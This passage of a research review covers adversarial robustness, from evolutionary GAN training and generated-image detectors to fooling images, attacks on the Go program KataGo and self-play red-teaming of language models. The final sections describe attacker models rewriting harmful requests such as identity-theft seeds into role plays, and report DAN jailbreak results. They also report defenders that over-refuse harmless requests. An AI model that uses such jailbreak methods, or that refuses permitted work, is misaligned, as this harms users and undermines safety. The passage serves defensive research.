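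The benefit was not clear for images of faces. On CelebA, the average FID was 31.9 for a single pair, 30.3 for four cells and 30.6 for sixteen, and the differences were not statistically significant. The amount of computing grew roughly in proportion to the number of cells. Toutouh and O'Reilly (2021), in *Signal Propagation in a Gradient-Based and Evolutionary Learning System*, later arranged the cells in a ring, which cut computing time by 14% to 41% without a significant change in quality.

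### Mustangs and a weak baseline

Toutouh, Hemberg and O'Reilly (2019) combined the two approaches in *Spatial Evolutionary Generative Adversarial Networks*. In their method, Mustangs, each cell of a Lipizzaner grid uses a randomly chosen one of E-GAN's three losses for every batch of training images. They gave each method nine hours of computing on MNIST and repeated the experiment 30 times. The last column measures how far the generated digits were from the right proportions, where 0 is a perfect match.

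| Method | Median FID | Error in digit proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Mustangs, nine cells | 43.2 | 0.180 |
| Lipizzaner, minimax loss | 46.1 | 0.171 |
| Lipizzaner, heuristic loss | 52.7 | 0.115 |
| Lipizzaner, least-squares loss | 381.8 | 0.365 |
| E-GAN | 481.6 | 0.534 |
| Single GAN | 459.6 | 0.516 |

About half the digits generated by E-GAN and the single GAN were 3s, and neither produced any 4s or 7s. Mustangs had the best FID, though Lipizzaner with the heuristic loss produced a more even mix of digits. GANs using the least-squares loss performed poorly even when trained on the grid.

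The gap between the grids and the other methods is probably exaggerated. The grid methods used FID to choose their final mixtures, and E-GAN had less than a third of the computing time its inventors used for larger images. The single GAN also did suspiciously badly. In Schmiedlechner and colleagues' experiments, which used the same digits and networks of the same size, nearly all the single pairs scored below 70, and only 18 scored above 500. Toutouh and colleagues may therefore have compared Mustangs with a poorly configured GAN.

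On CelebA, four-cell versions of Mustangs and Lipizzaner with the minimax loss had nearly equal median FIDs, 36.1 and 36.4, but Mustangs varied much less from run to run. The experiment did not include a single generator-discriminator pair for comparison.

### Evolving the networks' structure

*Coevolution of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Costa, Lourenço and Machado, 2019) introduced COEGAN, which evolves the design of the networks. A mutation can add, remove or change a layer. Gradient descent still trains the weights, and a new network inherits its parent's weights where the layers match. COEGAN groups networks with similar designs into species, which protects a new design while it trains.

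In *COEGAN*, Costa, Correia and colleagues (2019) tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Ten generators each trained against ten discriminators. The comparison GAN used a standard design, DCGAN, and received as much training as each network in the population, so the whole population received about ten times as much.

COEGAN had a better FID than DCGAN on both datasets but a worse Inception score. COEGAN selected generators by FID, so its better FID is less impressive than it looks. No run showed signs of mode collapse, although the team had claimed in its first paper only that the method "partially solves" the problem.

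In *Exploring the Evolution of GANs through Quality Diversity* (2020), Costa and colleagues added novelty search with local competition to the evolution of GANs. They measured novelty by how much the network designs differed, so it did not directly reward variety in the generated images. They considered MAP-Elites but judged that an archive of large networks would require too many computing resources.

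Over 15 runs on MNIST, the original COEGAN had an average FID of 36.8. Local competition lowered it to 35.2, which was not a significant improvement. Global competition, in which each network competed with the whole population, lowered it significantly, to 24.3. Both new versions evaluated twice as many networks per generation as the original, so the extra evaluation alone can't explain the gain from global competition. Protecting unusual designs from strong competitors apparently kept many poor ones in the population. On CelebA, the version with global competition improved steadily while DCGAN repeatedly broke down, but its faces were still worse than those of the best GANs of the time.

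### After diffusion models

Most leading image generators are now diffusion models, which remove noise from an image in many small steps, or autoregressive models, which produce an image piece by piece. Neither kind needs to train against a discriminator, so methods for stabilizing GAN training are less useful than they were in 2018. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, associate GANs with early benchmarks for detecting generated images.

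Work on the population methods seems to have been concentrated between 2018 and 2021. *IE-GAN* (2021) extended E-GAN with a way to combine two generators. None of these experiments produced images larger than 128 by 128 pixels. Discriminators are still used as components of other systems. For example, one helped train the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses images.

### A good discriminator can be a poor detector

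The population studies tested whether GAN training stays stable. None of them altered images to deceive a trained discriminator, so they provide no evidence about resistance to adversarial inputs. They also didn't test the discriminators on fakes from unrelated generators.

A generator can keep flaws that another network easily finds, even after training against its own discriminator. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, trained separate classifiers on faces from 15 copies of StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic portraits. The classifiers then recognised 99.3% of the fakes from ten other copies. All the copies had learned similar flaws that their own discriminators had not removed.

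Pathak and Dufour then trained new generators to fool their own discriminators and a classifier from each earlier round. In each round, they trained new classifiers only on that round's generators. The table shows the percentage of fakes that the classifiers recognised.

| Classifiers from | Generators 0 | Generators 1 | Generators 2 | Generators 3 | Generators 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 99.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
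| Round 1 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Round 2 | 0.1 | 73.4 | 95.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Round 3 | 0.4 | 86.8 | 18.4 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| Round 4 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 6.8 | 85.8 |

The classifiers did well on unseen generators from their own round, a test at the second of the five levels. They failed almost completely against the next round's generators, which had trained to fool classifiers of the same kind, a test at the third level. The generators' image quality stayed about the same, with an average FID between 36 and 37. Later classifiers could not recognise the original fakes, as the first column shows. Keeping some old fakes in the training data, as in a hall of fame, might have prevented this, but Pathak and Dufour did not try it.

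When new generators had to fool only the latest classifier, they alternated between two sets of flaws, escaping the classifier from the previous round but not the one from the round before that. Fooling one design of classifier also didn't guarantee fooling another. Generators that reduced detection by unseen ResNet-50 classifiers to 5% were still caught 51% of the time by Inception-v3 classifiers.

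### Detectors on unfamiliar generators

*Deepfake Detection using GAN Discriminators* (Aduwala, Arigala and colleagues, 2021) tested discriminators as detectors. They did poorly on videos from unknown sources, even in combination. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023), which studies purpose-built detectors, offers a likely explanation. A classifier trained on one GAN learns that GAN's characteristic traces and labels anything without them as real, so it doesn't have to learn what real images have in common.

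Recent detectors have the same weakness. Ding and colleagues collected images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026 and matched them with an equal number of real images. Fifteen published detectors scored between 39% and 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Several labelled almost everything as real. The team then retrained the detectors on a small part of the collection and tested them on the rest and on two other collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37. The table gives the accuracy of three published detectors and the team's own, MAFDNet.

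| Detector | As published | After retraining | On DailyBench | On Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND (2020) | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| AIDE (2025) | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| LTD (2026) | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| MAFDNet (2026) | n/a | 88.5% | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Retraining greatly improved detection of images from the generators in the training data, but much of the gain disappeared on the other collections. LTD had previously mistaken fake images for real ones, but after retraining it labelled 90% of the real images in DailyBench as fake. Differences in the real photographs may therefore explain part of the drop, along with the unfamiliar generators.

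*SciFigDetect* (2026) more clearly isolates the effect of changing the generator. A detector trained on scientific figures from Google's Nano Banana scored 97.6% on that generator and 28.4% on figures from a GPT model. Training on figures from both raised its average accuracy to 95.6%, but that does not show how it would perform on a third generator.

Some unseen generators' images are much easier to detect than others. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called FOX was 99.7% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 72.9% accurate on GPT-Image-1.5, although it had trained on neither. A high score on one unfamiliar generator is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another. These tests are also fairly gentle, since the generators' developers were presumably trying to make good images rather than to evade these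 detectors.

*μFlow* (2026) avoids learning a particular generator's traces by training only on real images of faces. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead returns to a setup similar to a GAN, but the aim is to produce a detector. The method uses the detector's outputs to steer a generator towards realistic images that are hard for the detector to classify, then trains the detector on them. This improved detection of unseen generators on several benchmarks. However, the method can only vary generators that the developers already have, so a new kind of generator may leave traces that the detector has never encountered.

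## Retraining image classifiers and Go programs against found attacks

Developers can test an evolved defence by training a model on the attacks found against it and then searching for attacks again. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this with image classifiers, using MAP-Elites to search for attacks.

### Images that mean nothing to people

Their archive had one cell for each of the classifier's classes, and an image's fitness was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to the cell's class. The team had hoped that evolution would produce images of recognisable objects, but it produced patterns that meant nothing to people and that classifiers labelled with near certainty.

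The search described images in two ways. One stored every pixel as a separate number and produced images like television static. The other used a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small evolved network that computes each pixel's colour from its position and tends to produce symmetry and repeated shapes. On MNIST, both methods produced images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence, for every digit. ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder, with a median confidence of 21.6% for separate pixels and 88.1% for CPPNs. The same classifier had a median confidence of 86.7% on real photographs that it labelled correctly.

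Many of the CPPN images contained a fragment of the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. A classifier only has to tell its classes apart, so it can rely on a few distinctive details and ignore the rest of the object.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to train the weakness away:

1. Evolve images that fool the current classifier.
2. Add them to the training data as an extra class, "fooling images".
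3. Train a new classifier on the enlarged data.
4. Evolve images against the new classifier, and repeat.

Repeated retraining on fooling images failed to protect MNIST classifiers against new ones. These images made up about a quarter of the fifteenth classifier's training data, but it still classified newly evolved ones with a median confidence of 99.15%. Median confidence had dropped to 73% for the fourth classifier and 76% for the seventh, but recovered in the next round each time.

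Nguyen and colleagues retrained their ImageNet network once, with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number in an ordinary class. The network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. They suspect that CPPN patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits.

In another test, the team gave the retrained ImageNet classifier 70 CPPN images from Picbreeder, a website where people had bred such images into recognisable objects. The classifier put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had apparently learned the general look of CPPN images, much as a detector learns the traces of one GAN. This made further CPPN attacks harder, but it also led the classifier to reject pictures that people could recognise, which resembles over-refusal. The second search used only CPPNs, so it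 did not show whether the classifier would also have resisted images of static or images made by following gradients, both of which had fooled the original.

### Resistance to one kind of change

Adversarial training usually has a narrower aim, which is to keep a classifier's answer correct when someone slightly alters a real photograph. There are several ways to measure how large an alteration $d$ is:

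$$\lVert d \rVert_\infty = \max_i |d_i|, \qquad \lVert d \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2}, \qquad \lVert d \rVert_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |d_i|$$

The earlier limit of 8 steps per colour value is an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which lets the attacker change every value a little. An $\ell_1$ limit caps the total change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot.

Classifiers trained to resist one type of attack often remain vulnerable to others. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and measured 71.0% accuracy against them. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose the more damaging of an $\ell_\infty$ and an $\ell_1$ attack for each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between an $\ell_\infty$ attack and a small rotation and shift. Training on $\ell_1$ attacks carried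 over better, with 53.4% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

These failures lie outside the threat model used in training, so they are not strictly overfitting to known attacks, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within that threat model. Kang, Sun and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from six attacks that developers are asked not to train on (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019). One is an $\ell_1$ attack. The others warp the image, alter its JPEG encoding, or add fog, snow or a striped texture, each adjusted to cause as many errors as possible.

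Their score compares a model $M$ with models trained specifically against attack $A$, at six strengths $\varepsilon_k$:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ achieved at that strength. A score of 50 means the model is half as accurate as the best models trained against $A$. The table gives results for a 100-class version of ImageNet.

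| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against $\ell_\infty$ | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, up to 4 steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, up to 16 steps | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, up to 32 steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, up to 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

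Training on one kind of attack gave considerable protection against others. However, raising the $\ell_\infty$ limit from 4 steps to 16 improved the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks but lowered the average score against unforeseen ones. A developer who tested only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have chosen the model with less general protection.

Kang and colleagues also tested AugMix, which mixes random edits into the training images but uses no attacks. It raised the average score of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2, much less than adversarial training achieved, but did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

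### Training on several kinds at once

Training on more kinds of attack helped only slightly in the last row of the table, where adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to $\ell_2$ training doubled the computation and raised the average score by 0.2.

Tramèr and Boneh had more success when they tested a classifier on the same kinds of attack they had trained it on. For each CIFAR-10 image, they generated an $\ell_\infty$ and an $\ell_1$ attack and trained on the more damaging one. When the attacker could use either attack on each image, accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 16.4% after training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone. It could have reached 66.2% if learning to resist one attack had not weakened the classifier against the other.

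They also showed that two kinds of resistance can conflict. Suppose a classifier must decide whether an input's label is +1 or −1, using one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue usually equals the label. Each weak clue is mostly noise and averages only 0.02 times the label. The sum of the weak clues averages 200 times the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

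An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can move every clue by 0.04 shifts the sum by 400, which usually reverses its sign, but hardly affects the strong clue. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier can therefore resist the first attacker by relying on the strong clue, or the second by relying on the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, averaged over the two attacks, no classifier can do better than guessing in this problem. The conflict is less severe for real images, as the loss of about five points on CIFAR-10 indicates.

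A classifier trained on two kinds of change may still be vulnerable to a mixture of them. One CIFAR-10 classifier trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each.

On MNIST, training on all three norms made the classifier look more robust than it was. Most of an MNIST image is black, and the classifier learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. An $\ell_\infty$ attack could not make black pixels bright enough to matter. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack could, but small increases in brightness below the threshold did not change the output, so gradient-based methods such as PGD had no gradient to follow, a problem called gradient masking. The classifier seemed to resist $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks until Tramèr and Boneh tried methods that need no gradients,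 which reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Changing the attack method is the fourth of the five levels of test.

### Unseen changes in 2026

Another approach is to clean an image before classifying it, usually by reconstructing it with a generative model. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports a defence of this kind that was 65.1% accurate on CIFAR-10 under unseen $\ell_1$ attacks and 73.6% under unseen $\ell_2$ attacks. This is substantial protection, though the classifier still mislabelled more than a quarter of the images under each kind of attack, in a simple ten-class task. Cleaning can also make gradients hard to compute, so such defences need the same check for gradient masking as the MNIST classifiers.

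*AMRM-Pure* tests pixel changes under other norms, which are fairly similar to the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack. Attackers can also paste a conspicuous patch onto an image. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combines patches with ordinary image noise and tests detectors on patches they were not trained on.

Resistance to small changes does not give a classifier human-like categories either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches this conclusion from tests of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, using images generated with four of them. The mismatch that Nguyen and colleagues found between what people and classifiers recognise is therefore at least partly separate from the weakness that adversarial training addresses.

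Protection against unseen changes is thus partial, and a developer has to measure it separately for each kind of change. It is also hard to tell how much of the shortfall is a failure to generalise and how much arises because resistance to one kind of change conflicts with resistance to another. This difficulty mostly does not arise in the board game Go.

### A strategy that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

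In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to enclose territory. They capture each other's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learned the game through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of positions the search examines before each move, called "visits", largely determines how well KataGo plays. With a few thousand visits, it is much stronger than any human.

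Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker could make only legal moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but not see or change the network's weights. It trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

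The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

Repeating the attack on the patched program revealed a more serious weakness. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a single move can take over an hour.

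The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats strong human players, but the attacker is not good at Go and even weak amateurs beat it easily, so the results are intransitive. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and, without help from a computer, won over 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that arise during the cyclic attack. Some months later, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the updated program at 32 visits. After more training against updated versions, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the same attack.

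### Three defences for Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this contest for another year in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and added two defences of their own. The table shows results from both studies. The last column gives the later study's estimates of the attacker's training computation as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Relative computation |
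|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
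| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first defence was KataGo's own training on selected positions. This training had run for a year by December 2023, but new attackers still beat KataGo. One used an unfamiliar trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position.

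KataGo's developers added positions from these newer attacks to its training. By May 2024, the December cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker against the May program for 293 days of computing on one V100 GPU, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Tests with only the December cyclic attacker and the gift attacker would have suggested that KataGo was almost immune.

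The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were self-play. Games from earlier rounds stayed in KataGo's training data. The team had not planned this, but it worked like a hall of fame. Each new defender usually beat all the previous attackers, given at least 16 visits. KataGo had made historical progress in Simione and Nolfi's sense, with no sign of the cycling seen in the three-by-three game.

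Yet the final defender lost 42% of its games to the next attacker even when it searched with 65,536 visits. The team also trained another attacker outside the nine rounds. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attacker had remained effective against the original KataGo with far more search. The nine rounds therefore made some attacks harder but did not remove the underlying weakness.

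The percentages in the last column understate the compute needed for attacks relative to defence, because the defender's total includes the roughly 21,700 processor-days of KataGo's initial Go training. The rounds of attack and defence added about 6,600 processor-days. The separate attacker needed about 1,400, roughly a fifth of the amount used in those rounds.

The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The 2022 version that the arms race started from won 66% of its games against the final defender, with both playing at 4,096 visits.

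For the third defence, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. Some researchers had suspected that local processing made large rings hard to recognise. The new program reached the level of top human players with enough search, but a retrained cyclic attacker won 78% of games against it. This shows that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness, although the attacker used more than four times as much computation as its target. Tseng and colleagues also cite work from the same year by Wu and colleagues, who combined the two designs. The hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still misjudged some cyclic positions.

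### What Go isolates

The rules of Go determine who has won, so neither side can exploit a judge's mistakes, as an attacker or defender can when a language model does the scoring. Nobody has to decide, as with image classifiers, whether fog has made an object unrecognisable. Every attack consists of legal moves, so new attacks fall within the threat model the defender trained for. When KataGo resists old attackers but loses to new ones, it has therefore overfitted to known attacks in the strict sense.

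Lack of ability is also an implausible explanation, because a human amateur can stop the cyclic attack by capturing the small group of stones inside the ring before the ring is in danger. The attacks in the nine rounds differed mainly in the shape and position of the stones, and people had no more trouble with one version than another. But KataGo had to learn the variations more or less separately, even though its training contained many examples of the same idea.

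Self-play may be part of the cause. A program that plays only itself never meets an opponent who plays badly but sets one effective trap. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites research by Trudeau and Bowling suggesting that self-play from the opening position gives a program too little practice with important positions deep in the game. Starting some games from chosen positions helps, but someone first has to know which positions to choose.

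Both Go teams suggest training with populations of opponents, for example through policy-space response oracles. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared such methods in a two-player game and found that agents trained with them were generally harder to exploit than an agent trained alone. But when the researchers froze each agent and trained a new attacker against it, the attacker eventually won more than half its games.

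Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, because KataGo learned to resist each fixed attacker with fairly little computation. The bottleneck was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence in their nine rounds. Samvelyan points out that MADRID, the search that found weaknesses in a football program, doesn't need to train an attacker. It might give KataGo a wider range of positions to practise, though it would not show whether an opponent could bring them about in a real game.

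## Training language models as attacker and defender

Unlike a game of Go, a contest in which one language model tries to make another misbehave usually needs a further model as judge.

Early versions of this contest ran in separate rounds. In MART (Ge et al., 2023), an attacking model and its target took turns training. Ma et al. (2023) treated the contest as a formal game between separate agents that could attack over several messages. Newer methods use reinforcement learning to let both sides adapt every few steps. Each model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards.

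### One training step

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, trained a separate attacker and defender in steps like this:

1. The program draws a seed request from a collection that is half harmful and half harmless. Suppose the seed asks how to steal someone's identity.
2. The attacker reasons privately and rewrites the request, perhaps as part of a role play.
3. The defender receives only the rewritten request and writes four responses.
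4. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, labels each response as safe or unsafe, and as a refusal or an answer.
5. The program converts the labels into rewards. A safe response earns 1 and an unsafe one −1. The defender gains another 0.5 for refusing a harmful seed or answering a harmless one, and loses 0.5 for doing the opposite.
6. The update makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

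Suppose two of the four responses refuse, one gives general advice on preventing identity theft, and one gives the instructions. Their rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The update depends on how each reward $r_i$ compares with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the values of $A_i$ are 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. Training reinforces the refusals, discourages the instructions, and neither reinforces nor discourages the advice. If all four responses had been refusals, the defender would have learned nothing, as in disengagement.

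Training alternates between the attacker and the defender every 15 steps. During the attacker's turn, the program freezes the defender, and the attacker writes four versions of each seed. Each version earns the negative of the defender's reward, plus 0.5 if it follows the required format or minus 0.5 if it doesn't.

With these numbers, a defender that refuses everything averages a reward of 1.0, compared with 1.5 for a perfect defender and 0 for one that complies with every request. The reward therefore only mildly discourages blanket refusal.

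### One model, two adapters or two models

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses one set of weights for both the attacker and the defender. Each role's reasoning is hidden from the other, so the defender can't read the attacker's plan.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also use one model, in a method called Safety Self-Play. They add a pool of past failures, which holds attacks that beat the defender and goals for which the attacker found no working attack. The program replays the items with the highest priority:

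$$\text{priority}_i = (1 - \bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on the item, from 0 to 1, $n_i$ is how often the program has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c$ is a constant. With $c = 0.5$ and 100 items, an attack with a reward of 0.25 and eight replays has a priority of 1.11. An attack with a reward of 0.5 and no replays has a priority of 1.57, so the program replays it first, even though the defender handles it better.

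The pool resembles a hall of fame, except that the program deletes an item once the reward on it passes a threshold. Unsolved attacks therefore stay in training, but the pool cannot be used to detect whether the defender later forgets a solved one.

La Malfa and colleagues expected the two roles to interfere, so they proposed Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which trains a separate adapter for each role on a frozen base model. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured this interference in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the cosine similarity between the attacker's and the defender's gradients. A value of 1 means that both push the weights in the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions. Over 500 episodes, the average was −0.0083 with shared weights and −0.0001 with separate adapters. Only the first average is clearly different from zero.

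The gradients therefore conflicted, but they were almost perpendicular. Gradients from single episodes are noisy, so updates averaged over a batch may conflict more. The measurement also doesn't show how much the conflict weakens the defender.

Fully separate models avoid the problem. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) use them in AdvGame, their method from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, partly because they consider any model that can write harmful attacks on request unsafe as a defender. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train three copies of a Qwen3 model in turn, one to attack, one to defend and one to evaluate.

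### What counts as a good response

The methods also disagree about what the defender should do with a harmful request.

| Method | Weights | Best response to a harmful request | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | Refusal | Guard model, usually WildGuard |
| Safety Self-Play | Shared | Refusal or safe redirection | Language model, score from 1 to 5 |
| MAGIC | Separate | Refusal | Guard model, Qwen3Guard |
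| AdvGame | Separate | Safe, related information | Language model that compares two responses |
| TriPlay-RL | Separate | Safe guidance | Third model, trained during the game |

TriPlay-RL scores an unsafe response −1, a plain refusal 0 and safe guidance 1. Safety Self-Play has the riskiest scoring of the five because it trains on 5,000 harmful goals and rewards only safety, so a defender that refused everything would get a perfect score.

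AdvGame replaces scores with comparisons because language models are better at choosing between two responses than at rating one. The defender writes two responses to each attack $x$, the judge picks a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

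Here $\pi$ is the current defender, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model, $\sigma$ the sigmoid function and $\beta$ a constant set to 0.1. At the start, the fraction equals 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner becomes 20 times as likely as it was originally and the loser half as likely, the fraction is 40 and the loss falls to 0.53.

Paulus and colleagues also abandoned the zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. In AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful seed only if the defender complies, and on a harmless seed only if the defender deflects. Gibberish then helps neither side, and the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful.

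### Safety, refusals and general ability

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The first three columns of results are attack success rates on fixed collections of jailbreaks. The fourth is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, and Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to difficult ordinary questions. All figures are percentages.

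| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 98.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 69.9 | 41.0 |

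AdvGame did much better on Qwen. On Llama, it refused almost a third of the harmless requests and remained vulnerable to DAN, a collection of prompts that tell a model to act as a character without rules. Self-RedTeam's Llama results may be unfairly low, because Paulus and colleagues trained that model themselves. Liu and colleagues' own version answered 94% of the harmless requests.

AdvGame also had far more resources than Self-RedTeam. It could use 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours and had a judge several times larger, while Self-RedTeam used four GPUs for two to four hours. A version of AdvGame that uses scores instead of comparisons is closer to Self-RedTeam. Its success rates on Qwen were 14.9% on HarmBench, 22.3% on WildJailbreak and 31.7% on DAN, so separate models and the new rewards probably account for only part of AdvGame's advantage.

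Paulus and colleagues also tested LifelongSA, an earlier method with alternating rounds. Only 1.3% of the HarmBench attacks succeeded against its defender, but the defender answered just 11% of the harmless requests and scored 4.4% on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off. With self-play alone, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary instruction following, fell from 37% to 21%. Mixing in ordinary conversations raised the score to 38%, but the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 27% to 37%.

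MAGIC reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 19.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 58.3% to 7.6% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller model kept its AlpacaEval score, while the larger one's fell from 38% to 31%. The smaller model still answered 97% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, and the larger one answered 94%.

Tan and colleagues trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For the largest model, attack success fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, while scores in mathematics, science and programming hardly changed. These results don't show whether the model refuses harmless requests more often.

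Wang and colleagues tested Safety Self-Play on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Qwen, six other attack methods succeeded 1.3% to 3.0% of the time against Safety Self-Play, compared with 6.2% to 26.8% against MART and 38.6% to 94.5% with no defence. Because of how the method scores responses, these rates mean little without a matching test on harmless requests.

### How unfamiliar the test attacks were

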